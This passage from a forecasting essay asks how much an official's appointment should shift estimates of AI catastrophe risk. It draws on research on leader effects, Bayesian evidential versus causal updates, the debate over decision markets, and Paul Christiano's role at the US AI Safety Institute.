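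The comparison is necessary because the first number can be very misleading. For the mayors of large US cities, the model explains 60.8% of the variation in employment growth with the actual terms and 60.6% on average with shuffled terms, so the 60.8% alone doesn't show that mayors matter. Cities have good and bad decades, and almost any division of the years into terms will reflect them.

The table gives some results. The p-value is the share of shuffled orders that did at least as well as the real order, so a low p-value is evidence that leaders matter.

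| Leaders | Outcome | Share of variation attributed to leaders | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| World leaders | Economic growth | 24% | 0.003 |
| In countries that were always autocracies | Economic growth | 23% | 0.053 |
| In countries that were always democracies | Economic growth | 0% | 0.506 |
| US governors | Employment | 0% | 0.998 |
| US governors | Property crime | 18% | 0.038 |
| Mayors of large US cities | Violent crime | 0% | 0.690 |
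| American football coaches (NFL) | Wins | 21% | 0.015 |
| Basketball coaches (NBA) | Wins | 30% | below 0.001 |

Chief executives of large companies had a statistically significant effect on only one of nine outcomes, the amount of cash their firms held. Even if chief executives made no difference, nine independent tests would produce at least one such result about 37% of the time.

Berry and Fowler translate the 24% for world leaders into about 1.5 points of growth a year for a leader one standard deviation above average, almost exactly what Jones and Olken found. They seem to have calculated this as 24% of the 6-point standard deviation of growth. If the 24% were a share of the variance, as such figures usually are, the answer would be nearly 3 points, so the two studies may agree less closely than they appear to.

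A result of zero could mean that the job gives its holder no influence, or that the selection process picks people who are about equally good. In the second case, replacing the leader with someone chosen at random might do a lot of damage. The method can also miss small effects, and it covers only what happens while the leader is in office.

Judging an appointee by results is likely to be hard. Berry and Fowler could not show that any NFL coach was better than average from his first four seasons alone, even though coaches clearly matter and every game has a score. An AI adviser might serve for two years without producing any result as clear as a game score.

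There is less evidence about offices below the head of government. Miller's *Swineherds and Hogs on Ice* applied the same shuffling technique to the chief judges of US state supreme courts and found no evidence that their personal leadership affected how often the court agreed. Despite the title, a chief judge has to persuade colleagues who each have a vote, as do many officials who chair committees.

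### Why most leaders are replaceable

In his 2011 dissertation, *The paths of glory*, the political scientist Gautam Mukunda proposes a theory of when individuals matter. Most organisations put future leaders through a long selection process, which he calls filtration. By the end, the candidates are so alike that it makes little difference which one gets the job. A leader who bypasses this process and then faces few constraints may do things that none of the other candidates would have done.

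He compares each leader with a likely alternative. Thomas Jefferson bought the Louisiana territory from France, but he was a filtered president, and Fortune's *Jefferson and Lincoln* (2013) explains that the likely alternatives, John Adams and James Madison, both supported the purchase and could have carried it out. Abraham Lincoln was unfiltered, and under William Seward, his main rival for the nomination, there might have been no civil war, according to KASU's *Decision Time*.

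Mukunda also tested the theory on historians' rankings of US presidents. He counted a president as unfiltered if they had spent less than eight years in national politics or similar office, which made 19 of 40 unfiltered. Whitford and Elkind (2012) report in *Does experience really count for leaders* that these 19 included seven of the ten best presidents and eight of the ten worst. If filtration made no difference, one would expect nine or ten of those twenty presidents to be unfiltered, well below the actual fifteen.

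The test has weaknesses. Historians may give more extreme ratings to presidents who governed in extreme times, whatever the presidents did. Four of the eight unfiltered presidents at the bottom (John Tyler, Millard Fillmore, Andrew Johnson and Calvin Coolidge) were vice-presidents who took over when a president died. This fits the theory, since they bypassed the usual selection, but they also took office in unusual circumstances. Whitford and Elkind doubt that the ranking is a consensus and find some of Mukunda's history unconvincing. Mukunda himself warned in an interview (Koch 2012, *The making of a stellar president*) that with so few presidents, a run of coincidences can look like a trend.

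If the theory is right, a forecaster should assign an unusual appointee a wider range of possible effects, but that alone is no reason to lower P(doom). Mukunda told Koch that choosing an unfiltered leader is a gamble and that insiders are the better choice on average. Mukunda thought Mitt Romney, then the Republican candidate for president, would matter profoundly if he won, but that no one could know what Romney would do. People who announce a five-point fall because the new official is an outsider have usually considered only the possible good outcomes.

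### Appointments that moved markets

Economists can also estimate what investors think an appointment is worth by using an event study, which measures how prices change in a short window around an announcement. In November 2008, during the financial crisis, news broke that Barack Obama had picked Timothy Geithner, the head of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, as Treasury Secretary. Researchers who studied the announcement explain in a VoxEU column that Geithner knew some financiers very well and had no social connection to many others, which created a natural comparison group.

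*The value of connections in turbulent times* (Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues, 2016) found that shares in financial firms connected to Geithner beat those of other financial firms by about 6% after the first full day of trading and by about 12% after ten trading days. A 2013 draft put the ten-day figure at around 15%. The measures of connection included having headquarters in New York, having executives who met Geithner in 2007 or 2008, and having executives who sat on charity boards with him. When tax problems threatened his confirmation in January 2009, the connected firms lost value. That reversal makes it more likely that investors were reacting to Geithner himself, since other news about the new administration would have had to follow the same pattern.

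This is strong evidence that investors thought one appointment below the presidency mattered. But Acemoglu and colleagues found that new Treasury Secretaries do not typically raise the value of firms they have ties to. They attribute the Geithner effect to an acute crisis in which officials had unusual discretion. The study also compares connected firms with unconnected ones, so it measures which firms investors expected to gain. Its result would look the same whether Geithner had made the financial system safer, more dangerous or neither.

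Central bankers should also be a good test, because their decisions affect prices directly. Jones and Olken cite work by Christina and David Romer that links different chairs of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to different policies and economic results. When Donald Trump nominated Kevin Warsh as chair in January 2026, Argus Media called the market reaction mixed. An index of the dollar's value rose about 0.7%, from 96.25 to 96.9, while Choe (2026) attributed a plunge in gold and a 31.4% fall in silver to the nomination.

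Interest rates, the thing a Fed chair has most control over, hardly moved. According to The Edge Singapore, the yield on two-year government bonds fell by three basis points and the yield on thirty-year bonds rose by two. Traders still expected the first rate cut in July and a second by December. The choice of chair would therefore seem far more important to someone who looked at silver than to someone who looked at bonds.

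These are one-day price changes without a comparison group like the one in the Geithner study, so other news and nervous selling may account for part of them. Warsh had not been the front-runner, and one investor quoted in Investment Week's *Kevin Warsh's surprise pick for Fed chair forces investors to rethink* said that nobody knew what he would do. The small moves in bonds could mean either that investors thought the chair, who has one of twelve votes on interest rates, could not change much, or that those who expected him to be strict and those who expected him to be lenient roughly cancelled each other out.

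### From growth to catastrophe

None of this research measures existential risk, and there are reasons to think it could mislead in either direction.

Economic growth results from millions of decisions, most of them not made by leaders, while a catastrophe might depend on a single order. An American president can order the use of nuclear weapons without anyone else's consent. The lack of a detectable effect of leaders on growth in democracies is therefore very weak evidence about how much a democratic leader affects the risk of nuclear war.

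Jones and Olken found no change in armed conflict after leaders died, but noted that conflicts may be too rare for their test to detect an effect. Nuclear war is far rarer. If its yearly chance were 1 in 1,000 under a cautious leader and 1 in 500 under a reckless one, then over a total of 285 years (five after each of the 57 deaths) we would expect about 0.3 wars with cautious successors and 0.6 with reckless ones. The most likely number is zero in both cases, so the study could miss a doubling of the risk.

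However, most of the political leaders in these studies ran countries, so the results probably overstate how much an adviser could change.

The research can still give a rough figure for one link in the causal chain, the chance that a different appointee would decide differently. The estimate here assumes that personal differences account for a quarter of the variance in how officials would decide a question, roughly in line with the larger effects that Berry and Fowler found, and that the situation accounts for the rest. If the question is evenly balanced and both influences are normally distributed, two candidates would decide it differently about 23% of the time. The figure is 14% if personal differences account for a tenth of the variance and 33% if they account for half. Candidates disagree less often about questions with an obvious answer.

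Two candidates who decide independently, each equally likely to say yes or no, would disagree only half the time. The calculation that produced a five-point effect used a 0.8 chance of disagreement, which requires candidates who are known to lean in opposite directions.

The chain also counts every different choice as a better one, but an appointee who differs from the runner-up will sometimes be worse. Suppose the cautious 0.3 is made up of a 0.2 chance of a better choice and a 0.1 chance of a worse one that does as much harm as the better one does good. The net figure is then 0.1, and the causal effect falls from 0.009 points to 0.003. If the generous 0.5 splits into 0.35 and 0.15, the effect falls from 0.42 points to about 0.17.

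### Arkhipov and Petrov

The best evidence that one person can matter enormously comes from two Soviet officers. One was Vasili Arkhipov, the chief of staff of a submarine brigade, who was aboard the submarine B-59 during the Cuban missile crisis. On 27 October 1962, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force B-59, which carried a nuclear torpedo, to the surface. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, later said that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have started and ordered the crew to ready the torpedo. In the best-known version of the story, three officers had to agree before the submarine could fire, and Arkhipov refused.

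On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre when the satellite system reported one American missile and then four more. He told his superiors it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real attack would involve many more than five missiles. He also did not trust the new system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He was right, and the system had probably mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missiles.

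It is uncertain how much depended on either man. Orlov's account appeared about forty years later, and other veterans of the submarine mission have questioned it. Even in Orlov's version, Savitsky lost his temper, talked to Arkhipov and the political officer, and then decided to surface, rather than being overruled by Arkhipov alone. Savitsky might have calmed down anyway. Petrov's job was to pass on warnings. He could not launch anything himself, and his superiors would have had to believe a warning and then act on it. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that neither country would have used nuclear weapons on the evidence of a single warning system, though it had an obvious interest in saying so.

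Petrov thought another officer in his place would have done worse. He said his colleagues were professional soldiers trained to follow orders, while he had a civilian education. If he was right, the choice of duty officer that night could have mattered a great deal, but nobody can check what another officer would have done with the same five missiles on the screen.

The two famous examples are also a poor basis for estimating how often such moments occur. People retell them because of how they ended, and rarely mention the thousands of officers who never faced such a decision. There is also a bias in the other direction, because if an officer had started a nuclear war, few historians might have survived to record it.

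A forecast about an appointment is made before anyone knows whether the official will face a crisis like the one Arkhipov faced on B-59. Suppose, generously, that his presence lowered the chance of nuclear war that day by 20 percentage points, and that when he was appointed he had a one-in-a-thousand chance of ever being in such a situation. Then his appointment lowered the expected existential risk by 0.02 percentage points, or by less if some nuclear wars would not have been existential catastrophes. Both inputs are invented, but an official can prevent a nuclear war even if appointing him barely lowered the estimated risk at the time.

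### Raising or lowering the estimate

About 0.2 is a reasonable starting estimate of the chance that two ordinary candidates would decide an evenly balanced question differently. The forecaster can then adjust it, but should count each fact in only one link of the chain. A long tenure, for example, already raises the chance that a consequential choice arises, so it should not also raise this estimate.

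Formal powers matter most when they apply directly to the choice in question. US governors differ in how much revenue they raise and how much federal aid they obtain, but Berry and Fowler found no clear effect on incomes or employment, which governors control much less. An official who can legally stop a company from training a model should therefore be assigned more influence than one who can only write a memo about it. A budget also helps, because an official with staff and money can test models or hire experts without having to persuade others each time. But none of these studies isolates the effect of a budget, so having one should not change the estimate much.

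Length of tenure deserves some weight apart from the number of decisions it brings, because officials need time to learn how the office works. Jones and Olken found stronger results when they looked only at leaders who had served for at least two years. A forecaster who expects an appointee to leave within a year should reduce the estimate of that appointee's effect.

If a candidate is unusual, the estimated chance that they would choose differently from others should be higher, perhaps 0.3 or 0.4, but so should the chance that that different choice would be a bad one. The net figure should rise only if the candidate's record shows which way they would go. Years of public support for a particular policy would show this, but a career outside politics would not be enough on its own.

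Each additional person with a veto makes it harder for an official to start something, but not to stop it. If three other offices can each block a new licensing scheme, and each has an independent 70% chance of agreeing, the scheme gets through only about a third of the time. An official with a veto can block a dangerous project without anyone's permission, but the veto makes a difference only if everyone else would have let the project go ahead. For an adviser with no veto or budget who comes from the same circle as the runner-up, a net figure of 0.05 is easier to defend than 0.3. A figure of 0.4 might be reasonable for an agency head who has the legal power to halt a training run and a long record of wanting to use it, if the runner-up had promised never to do so.

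## Separating what a decision causes from what it reveals

An agency head with the legal power to halt a training run can lower the risk by using it. But a forecaster may have good reason to lower an estimate on the day of the appointment even if the official never acts, because governments that choose such people tend to differ from other governments in ways that affect the risk. This evidential effect can be much larger than the causal effect and is usually the best defence of a large reported shift.

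### An official who does nothing

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that the government takes the risk from AI seriously. The forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at 8% if it does and 12% if it doesn't, so the overall estimate is:

0.3 × 8% + 0.7 × 12% = 10.8%

The government then appoints a respected safety researcher as its AI adviser. The forecaster thinks a serious government would have done this with probability 0.4, and any other government with probability 0.1. The total probability of the appointment was therefore 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.19, and serious governments account for 0.12 of that. Bayes' rule gives:

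P(serious | appointment) = 0.12 / 0.19 = 63%

In odds, the forecaster starts at 3:7, multiplies by a likelihood ratio of 4, and ends at 12:7. The new risk estimate is:

0.63 × 8% + 0.37 × 12% = 9.5%

The estimate has fallen by 1.3 points, although the adviser does nothing in this example. That drop is about three times the causal effect calculated earlier from the generous inputs, and almost 150 times the effect calculated from the cautious ones.

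### How far evidence can move the estimate

However strong the evidence of seriousness, it can't take this forecaster below 8%, which is what they would believe if they were certain that the government was serious. The largest possible fall is therefore 2.8 points. In general:

evidential shift = change in the probability of the hidden fact × difference in risk between worlds with and without it

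Here, that is 0.33 × 4 points, or about 1.3 points. For the same appointment to lower the estimate by five points, the hidden fact would have to change the risk by about 15 points. For a forecaster who starts at 10.8%, the risk would have to be about 15.3% without a serious government and 0.2% with one, so a serious government would have to remove nearly all of the risk.

People with higher starting estimates have more room to lower them. In one of the invented breakdowns for the forum user who went from 30% to 25%, the risk was 40% if governments never responded seriously and 10% if they did, and the chance of a serious response was one in three. An appointment with a likelihood ratio of 4 would raise that chance to two in three and lower the estimate from 30% to 20%, so a ten-point fall can be coherent even if the official does nothing.

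The dispute is then about whether risk is 30 points lower when the government is serious. Christiano's estimates of takeover risk with and without any effort to prevent it differ by about 35 points, and that difference covers everyone's efforts, including those of the AI companies. But a country with a serious government may also have a worried public and more careful companies. The 30 points would then include differences that the government didn't cause, which is fine in a forecast.

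### Patronage, publicity and bad news

The size of the shift depends heavily on the likelihood ratio. This table keeps the rest of the first example the same.

| Likelihood ratio | Chance that the government is serious | Risk estimate | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10.8% | 0 |
| 1.33 | 36% | 10.5% | 0.25 |
| 2 | 46% | 10.2% | 0.65 |
| 4 | 63% | 9.5% | 1.33 |
| 10 | 81% | 8.8% | 2.04 |
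| 100 | 98% | 8.1% | 2.71 |

If the president owes a loyal ally a job, the ally will probably get one whatever the president thinks about AI. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, so the appointment is hardly any evidence of the president's views on AI.

Publicity has a similar effect. After a widely reported AI accident, a government with no real interest in the problem may still appoint a famous researcher to show that it is acting. If the accident raises such a government's probability of appointing the researcher from 0.1 to 0.3, the ratio drops from 4 to 1.33, and the forecaster should lower the estimate by only a quarter of a point. The ratio is high only for decisions that a government would avoid unless it took the problem seriously, such as giving the new official a large staff and the power to stop the leading companies from training a model. Appointing a famous researcher with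 two assistants and no powers is much weaker evidence than the researcher's fame would suggest.

An appointment can also reveal bad news. Suppose officials may have seen secret test results showing that AI systems are more dangerous than the public knows. The forecaster gives this a 10% chance and puts the risk at 18% if it is true and 10% if it isn't, so the overall estimate is again 10.8%. If officials who had seen such results would appoint the researcher with probability 0.4 and other officials with probability 0.1, the appointment raises the chance that officials have seen them from 10% to 31%, and the risk estimate rises to 12.5%.

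The likelihood ratio is 4, as before, but the estimate goes up by 1.7 points. Even if the adviser lowered the risk by 0.42 points, which is a generous assumption, the forecaster's estimate would still be higher than it was before the announcement. The president would still have been right to make the appointment, because it reduced the risk. Similarly, a doctor's decision to order an urgent scan gives a patient reason to worry, even though the scan makes the patient safer.

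Someone who finds both explanations plausible may not know whether to raise or lower their estimate, but the timing can help. An appointment that carries out a strategy published a year earlier is more likely to reflect long-standing concern, while a hurried one after a classified briefing is a reason to worry.

### Counting the same fact twice

Governments often make several related decisions close together. Suppose the government appoints the researcher, then funds a testing agency and backs a treaty. Each of the three decisions would have a likelihood ratio of 4 on its own. A forecaster who subtracts 1.33 points for each ends up at 6.8%, which can't be right because it is below the 8% floor.

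Multiplying the likelihood ratios avoids that mistake. The odds that the government is serious rise from 3:7 to 192:7, or about 96%, and the risk estimate falls to 8.1%. But this is correct only if the decisions are independent once we know whether the government is serious. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) uses a toy example with this structure to explain how a forecaster can win many related bets by guessing one hidden fact. Somebody secretly flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, every later flip has a two-thirds chance of heads, and if it lands tails, a one-third chance. Each head observed in the later flips doubles the odds that the hidden coin landed heads, so three heads multiply the odds by eight.

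Political decisions are rarely that independent. If one White House aide planned the appointment, the agency and the treaty together, anybody who has seen the appointment should expect the other two. Suppose each later decision has probability 0.9 if the government is serious and 0.8 if it isn't. The three decisions together then multiply the odds that the government is serious by about 5 instead of 64. The estimate falls by 1.5 points, of which the agency and the treaty account for only 0.2. Their causal effects still add up, apart from any overlap, because an agency and a treaty can prevent different accidents.

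Unrelated news is also a problem. *CruxBench* (2026), a benchmark that measures how much the answer to one question changes the forecast for another, warns that a price movement may reflect several pieces of information that arrived together. A forecaster who updates once a month makes a similar mistake if they attribute the whole change to the month's best-known appointment.

### Why conditional forecasts mix the two effects

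The difference between two conditional forecasts, the probability of catastrophe if an appointment happens and the probability if it doesn't, includes what the appointment reveals as well as what it causes. In the first example, the risk is 9.5% with the appointment. Without it, the chance that the government is serious drops to 22%, and the risk is 11.1%. The appointment causes none of this 1.6-point gap. If the adviser also lowered the risk by 0.42 points, the gap would be 2.1 points, and the adviser would have caused only a fifth of it.

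Statisticians write the two quantities differently. P(doom | appointment) is the probability after seeing the appointment happen. P(doom | do(appointment)) is the probability if somebody makes it happen from outside, leaving the government's character unchanged. This is why the model statement near the beginning includes the question of what the forecaster would think if "some accident" had put the runner-up in the job. If the adviser does nothing, P(doom | do(appointment)) stays at 10.8%.

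The same gap appears in medicine. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the blogger Dynomight notes that people with high vitamin D levels are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels. But people with high levels are also thinner, richer and more likely to exercise, and randomised trials suggest that the vitamin itself does little.

In 2022, people betting internet points on a prediction site put the chance of a nuclear launch that year at 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine. Their bets implied a 5.4% chance if it didn't. Dynomight's essay *Prediction market does not imply causation* says a no-fly zone probably would raise the risk, since it could lead to clashes between NATO and Russian planes. But the declaration would also have revealed that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than people thought, and likely to take other risks. We can't tell from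 the two probabilities how much of the 12.6-point gap came from what the declaration would cause and how much from what it would reveal.

### Decision markets and the objection to them

This problem matters most for people who want to use such prices to make decisions. The economist Robin Hanson first posted the idea of decision markets in April 1996, according to his *My Best Idea* (2026). In a decision market, people bet on an outcome, and the market refunds their money unless a particular decision is made. A second market covers the opposite decision, and the decision-maker compares the prices. Hanson's *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?* (2013) describes futarchy, a system of government based on this principle, in which voters choose the goals and speculators bet on which policies would achieve them.

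Hanson has long wanted to try this on personnel decisions. According to notes published by Open Philanthropy (2014), he proposed markets on the share prices of Fortune 500 companies, conditional on whether the chief executive left in the next quarter. He guessed that starting them would cost about $1 million. It is easy to check whether a chief executive stays, and the consequences show up fairly soon, but neither is true of catastrophe.

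Dynomight objects that prices in such markets measure what a decision reveals as well as what it causes. Suppose that Elon Musk is a slightly bad chief executive of Tesla, but the chair of its board is rumoured to want to ruin him. If she fires him, the rumours are probably true, and she may damage the company to destroy his wealth. Traders would then expect a lower share price if Musk is fired, even though firing him would in itself raise the price.

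Hanson agrees that this can happen and calls it decision selection bias. *Decision Selection Bias* illustrates it with a board that knows more than the traders do. A simpler example, with invented numbers, shows how misleading it can be. There is a 60% chance that a company is in trouble, in which case its shares will be worth $80 under a new chief executive and $50 under the old one. Otherwise, they will be worth $90 under a new one and $100 under the old one. The board knows which is true and fires the chief executive only if the company is in trouble. Traders will therefore pay $80 for a share conditional on the firing and $100 conditional on no firing, so firing appears to cost $20 a share. But given what the traders know, shares would be worth an average of $84 if the board fired the chief executive regardless of the company's condition, and $70 if it kept the chief executive regardless.

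Hanson built his example as a worst case and thinks the problem is rare, arising only when the decision-maker uses information that the prices don't include. Dynomight thinks the problem is more fundamental, and that even a promise to follow the market would not remove it.

Dynomight's argument for this uses two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails, and nobody knows which. When the markets close, the organiser flips whichever coin has the higher price, pays $1 for heads, and refunds bets on the other coin. If traders will learn the truth about B before the close, they should pay far more than 59 cents for it, because either B turns out to always land heads and pays $1, or its price collapses and they get their money back.

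Bolton Bailey, a user of the prediction site Manifold, ran this experiment, and the price of coin B rose to about 90%. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that this price was badly biased. He blames the order of events: traders set a price, information comes out, and then somebody decides. In Bailey's version, the bias disappeared by the close because everyone knew by then which kind of coin B was.

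Dynomight has a variant in which it doesn't disappear. Each day there is a 1-in-30 chance that the markets resolve and a 1-in-30 chance that the organiser reveals the truth about B. The truth therefore has an even chance of coming out in time. If p is the fair price of a bet on B, and B is flipped unless traders have learned that it always lands tails, then:

p = 0.5 × (0.59 + 0.41p) + 0.5 × 0.59

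This makes p about 74 cents, well above the 60 cents for A. If the markets resolve before the truth comes out, the organiser flips the worse coin. To address this, Hanson proposes holding a fresh market just before each moment when a decision is possible, with "wait" as an option.

The Manifold newsletter *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* calls the coin game artificial and compares it to gerrymandering, a real defect of elections that nobody thinks discredits republics. This is a fair defence of developing decision markets, but it is less help to someone reading conditional forecasts about an AI adviser. The conditions under which Hanson expects bias are normal for an appointment, because the president usually knows things that forecasters don't, the forecasts are often weeks old, and the decision depends on what has happened since they were made.

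Chen, Kash and colleagues point out in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* that only predictions about the chosen action can be checked. An expert who knows a lot about candidate A and little about B can therefore earn more from predictions if A gets the job, and so has a reason to talk B down. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) adds that if the decision-maker always picks the top-rated option, no scoring rule reliably makes honest prediction the expert's best strategy.

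### Remedies and what they cost

Changing the payouts alone won't fix the prices. Dynomight proves this for markets that always refund bets when the final price is below some threshold. Two traders might agree about what will happen if the bets stand, but disagree about what would have happened if the market had refunded them. Since no payout depends on the second question, both traders will pay the same price even though they view the option differently.

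Randomising some decisions does work, at least in principle. Dynomight describes a decision-maker who rolls a 20-sided die. If it lands on 1 to 19, everyone gets a refund and the decision-maker chooses freely, and may follow the market. If it lands on 20, the bets stand and a coin flip makes the decision. A coin flip reveals nothing about anyone's motives, so the bets measure only causal effects.

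If the decision-maker would otherwise have chosen the better candidate, the die and the coin together give a 2.5% chance of choosing the worse one. When the candidates differ by 0.42 points of risk, that raises expected risk by about 0.01 points. This is small compared with what is at stake, but it is hard to imagine a president letting dice choose an AI adviser, and Dynomight hopes that NATO won't randomise its no-fly zones. Hanson suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the changes a system would otherwise accept, which should be less dangerous than randomly adopting bad ones. But that gives clean estimates only of what happens without the change.

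Traders also lose interest when the market will probably refund their bets. Suppose a contract costs 50 cents and is worth 60. A buyer makes 20% on average if the bet stands, but if there is only a 5% chance of that, the expected return is 1%. The Manifold newsletter notes that a savings account might pay 4% a year. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes a scheme for betting on whether research findings hold up. The scheme multiplies payoffs by the inverse of the selection probability, so a 5% chance of selection makes them 20 times larger, and somebody has to guarantee those payments. Another critic of decision markets warns that if officials follow the prices in the refunded cases, a rich lobby can bid up its favourite and will usually get its money back.

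Other remedies don't randomize the decision, but they require more trust in the assumptions. Bets in a market could count only if a vote was nearly tied, so that chance more or less decided it. For an appointment, this might mean a Senate confirmation that passed or failed by one vote. But an official who barely got through may have less authority than one who won easily. It also helps if the appointment is next month and the outcome is years later, because the outcome can't have caused the appointment, though this doesn't remove the effect of the president's hidden motives.

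The most useful remedy for an individual forecaster is to hold the suspected hidden fact fixed. Dynomight dislikes this method, but it doesn't require a market. The forecaster estimates the risk with and without the appointment, first for a government that takes AI seriously and then for one that doesn't. In the first example, the four estimates are 8%, 8%, 12% and 12%, so the adviser has no effect on the risk. The method fails if the forecaster overlooks a hidden fact that matters, such as secret test results. It also fails if the adviser's main achievement would be to persuade the government to take AI seriously, because holding seriousness fixed excludes that effect.

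### Who needs which number

Anyone who wants the most accurate P(doom) should use everything the appointment reveals, whether or not the official will achieve anything. That estimate is the right one for a person deciding how much to save for retirement or a company buying insurance.

A president choosing between two advisers needs to know the causal effect of each choice. The president already knows how seriously the government takes AI, and can't make it take AI more seriously just by picking the adviser a serious government would have picked. Philosophers disagree about stranger cases, such as the Newcomb problem. In it, a very reliable predictor has put $1 million in a closed box only if it predicted that you would take that box and leave a second one containing $1,000. Price (2011) explains that people who take both boxes give priority to what their choice causes, while people who take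 only the closed box give priority to what their choice is evidence for. Few appointments involve a predictor like that, so the dispute makes little practical difference here.

However, an appointment can also have effects through what other people learn from it. If it leads AI companies to expect regulation and postpone a risky project, the appointment has lowered the risk before the official has done any work. That reduction is part of the appointment's causal effect, although a forecaster should check that the companies did not already have the same information.

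Donors also need the causal figure. The advocacy group spent $10 million on a one-in-ten chance of deciding an appointment. If only one of the forecaster's five points was causal and the other four came from what the choice revealed, the group paid $1 million per expected basis point instead of $200,000. The group's success also weakens the evidence from the appointment, because a government that appoints a safety researcher after a $10 million campaign may care less about AI than one that does so unprompted.

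## Subtracting what was already expected

The forecaster whose estimate fell from 10.8% to 9.5% when the government appointed a safety researcher had thought the appointment 19% likely. The 10.8% therefore already included some of the reduction in risk expected from it. If the forecaster had thought the appointment 95% likely, the earlier estimate would have included nearly all of that reduction, and the announcement would have changed it very little.

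### A formula for surprise

Call the probability of the appointment before the news q. The forecaster's current estimate should be a weighted average of the estimates they would hold in the two cases:

current risk = q × risk if it happens + (1 − q) × risk if it doesn't

Conservation of expected evidence is the rule that today's probability must equal the average of the probabilities a forecaster might hold after the news, weighted by how likely each is. If that average were lower than today's probability, the forecaster would already have a reason to lower the estimate.

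Now let D be the risk if the appointment happens minus the risk if it doesn't. Subtracting the current risk from each of the two possible estimates gives:

shift if it happens = (1 − q) × D

shift if it doesn't = −q × D

In the example, the risk is 9.47% with the appointment and 11.11% without it, so the difference, D, is −1.64 points. D includes both the appointment's effect on the risk and what the appointment reveals about it. If the prior probability of the appointment, q, is 19%, the announcement lowers the estimate by 1.33 points, and news that the job had gone to someone else would have raised it by 0.31 points. Weighted by their probabilities, the two changes cancel out.

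People break this rule when they treat every outcome as evidence for the same conclusion. Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* cites Friedrich Spee, a priest who described the logic of witch trials in 1631. Under that logic, a bad life proved the accused woman's guilt, and so did a good one, because witches pretend to be virtuous. A forecaster makes the same mistake if they raise their P(doom) when the president picks a safety researcher, reasoning that the government must know something terrible, but would also have raised it if the president had picked someone who dismisses the danger.

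The formula gives a quick test of a large reported shift. If someone says an announcement lowered their estimate by five points, a reader can ask how far they would have raised it if the appointment had fallen through.

| Chance of the appointment beforehand | D needed for a five-point fall | Rise if it had fallen through |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −5.3 points | 0.3 points |
| 19% | −6.2 points | 1.2 points |
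| 50% | −10 points | 5 points |
| 70% | −16.7 points | 11.7 points |
| 90% | −50 points | 45 points |

Someone who lowers their P(doom) by five points when an appointment they thought 90% likely is made should have been prepared to raise it by 45 points if the appointment fell through. Few people would have done that, so anyone who reports a five-point fall after a widely expected appointment must either have thought it much less certain than everyone else did or have overreacted.

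### When the news leaks first

If leaks had raised q from 19% to 70% before the announcement, the forecaster should have changed the estimate at that point. The shift is the change in q multiplied by D, so the leaks lower the estimate by 0.84 points and the announcement lowers it by another 0.49, for the same total of 1.33. If the appointment instead falls through after the leaks, the estimate rises by 1.15 points, nearly four times as much as it would have without them.

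Waiting also changes the estimate. If the 70% is spread evenly over the ten weeks after the leaks, and five weeks pass without an announcement, the chance that one will ever come drops to 54%, and the estimate should gradually rise back by 0.26 points. An announcement in the sixth week would then lower it by about 0.76 points instead of 0.49.

### Paul Christiano's appointment

Christiano's move into government in 2024 followed this pattern. VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported, citing at least two anonymous sources, that he was about to get a senior job at the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In April, Slashdot quoted Ars Technica as dating that report to the previous month. On 16 April, Commerce Secretary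 Gina Raimondo named him the institute's head of AI safety, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

Nobody seems to have published a probability for the appointment, so the numbers here are assumptions. If a forecaster gave it a 10% chance in February and 80% after the March report, and thought it would lower the risk by half a point, the report should have lowered their estimate by 0.35 points and the April announcement by another 0.10. A forecaster with the same views who missed the March report should have lowered theirs by the full 0.45 points in April. Both could be reporting their April shifts honestly, so q has to be the forecaster's own probability, not the public's.

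VentureBeat's sources also said that NIST staff were threatening to resign because they thought Christiano's links to effective altruism would compromise the institute's objectivity. A forecaster who believed them might have expected him to achieve half as much. The March report would then have lowered the estimate by only 0.15 points and the announcement by 0.05. Raimondo also named four other senior staff in the announcement, so it was not only news about Christiano.

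The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release. She left in February 2025, and Insurance Journal (2025) noted that her departure left the institute's direction uncertain under Donald Trump. The Trump administration reorganised it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In April 2026 the government hired a new director and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported.

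By November, the center had been renamed again and had no permanent leader, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). It had stopped publishing its research, and former officials said the government had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Its budget was $10 million a year, no more than the Senate majority leader had announced in March 2024 to set it up.

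Christiano stayed on through the change of administration as a senior technical adviser. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and its safety and security committee. The foundation said that in his government role he would keep out of all matters involving OpenAI and all model evaluations, although evaluating models had been a large part of his work there.

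How far a forecaster should have raised their risk estimate again depends on how much of this they expected in 2024. Suppose the appointment would lower the risk by half a point, but only if the institute stayed effective. A forecaster who gave that an even chance should have lowered their estimate by a quarter of a point, and later needed to raise it by only that much. One who assumed the institute would last needed to raise theirs by half a point. Both should have started before November 2026, because the 2024 election and each departure had already made the institute less likely to stay effective.

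Christiano's own estimates don't show whether the appointment helped. He told Patel (2026), in the interview *Paul Christiano*, that the risk of an AI takeover over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%. Unlike his 2023 estimates, this one is limited to a single year, and it reflects how fast AI has improved. The risk might have been slightly higher if he had never joined the institute.

### Rumour, nomination, confirmation and first use

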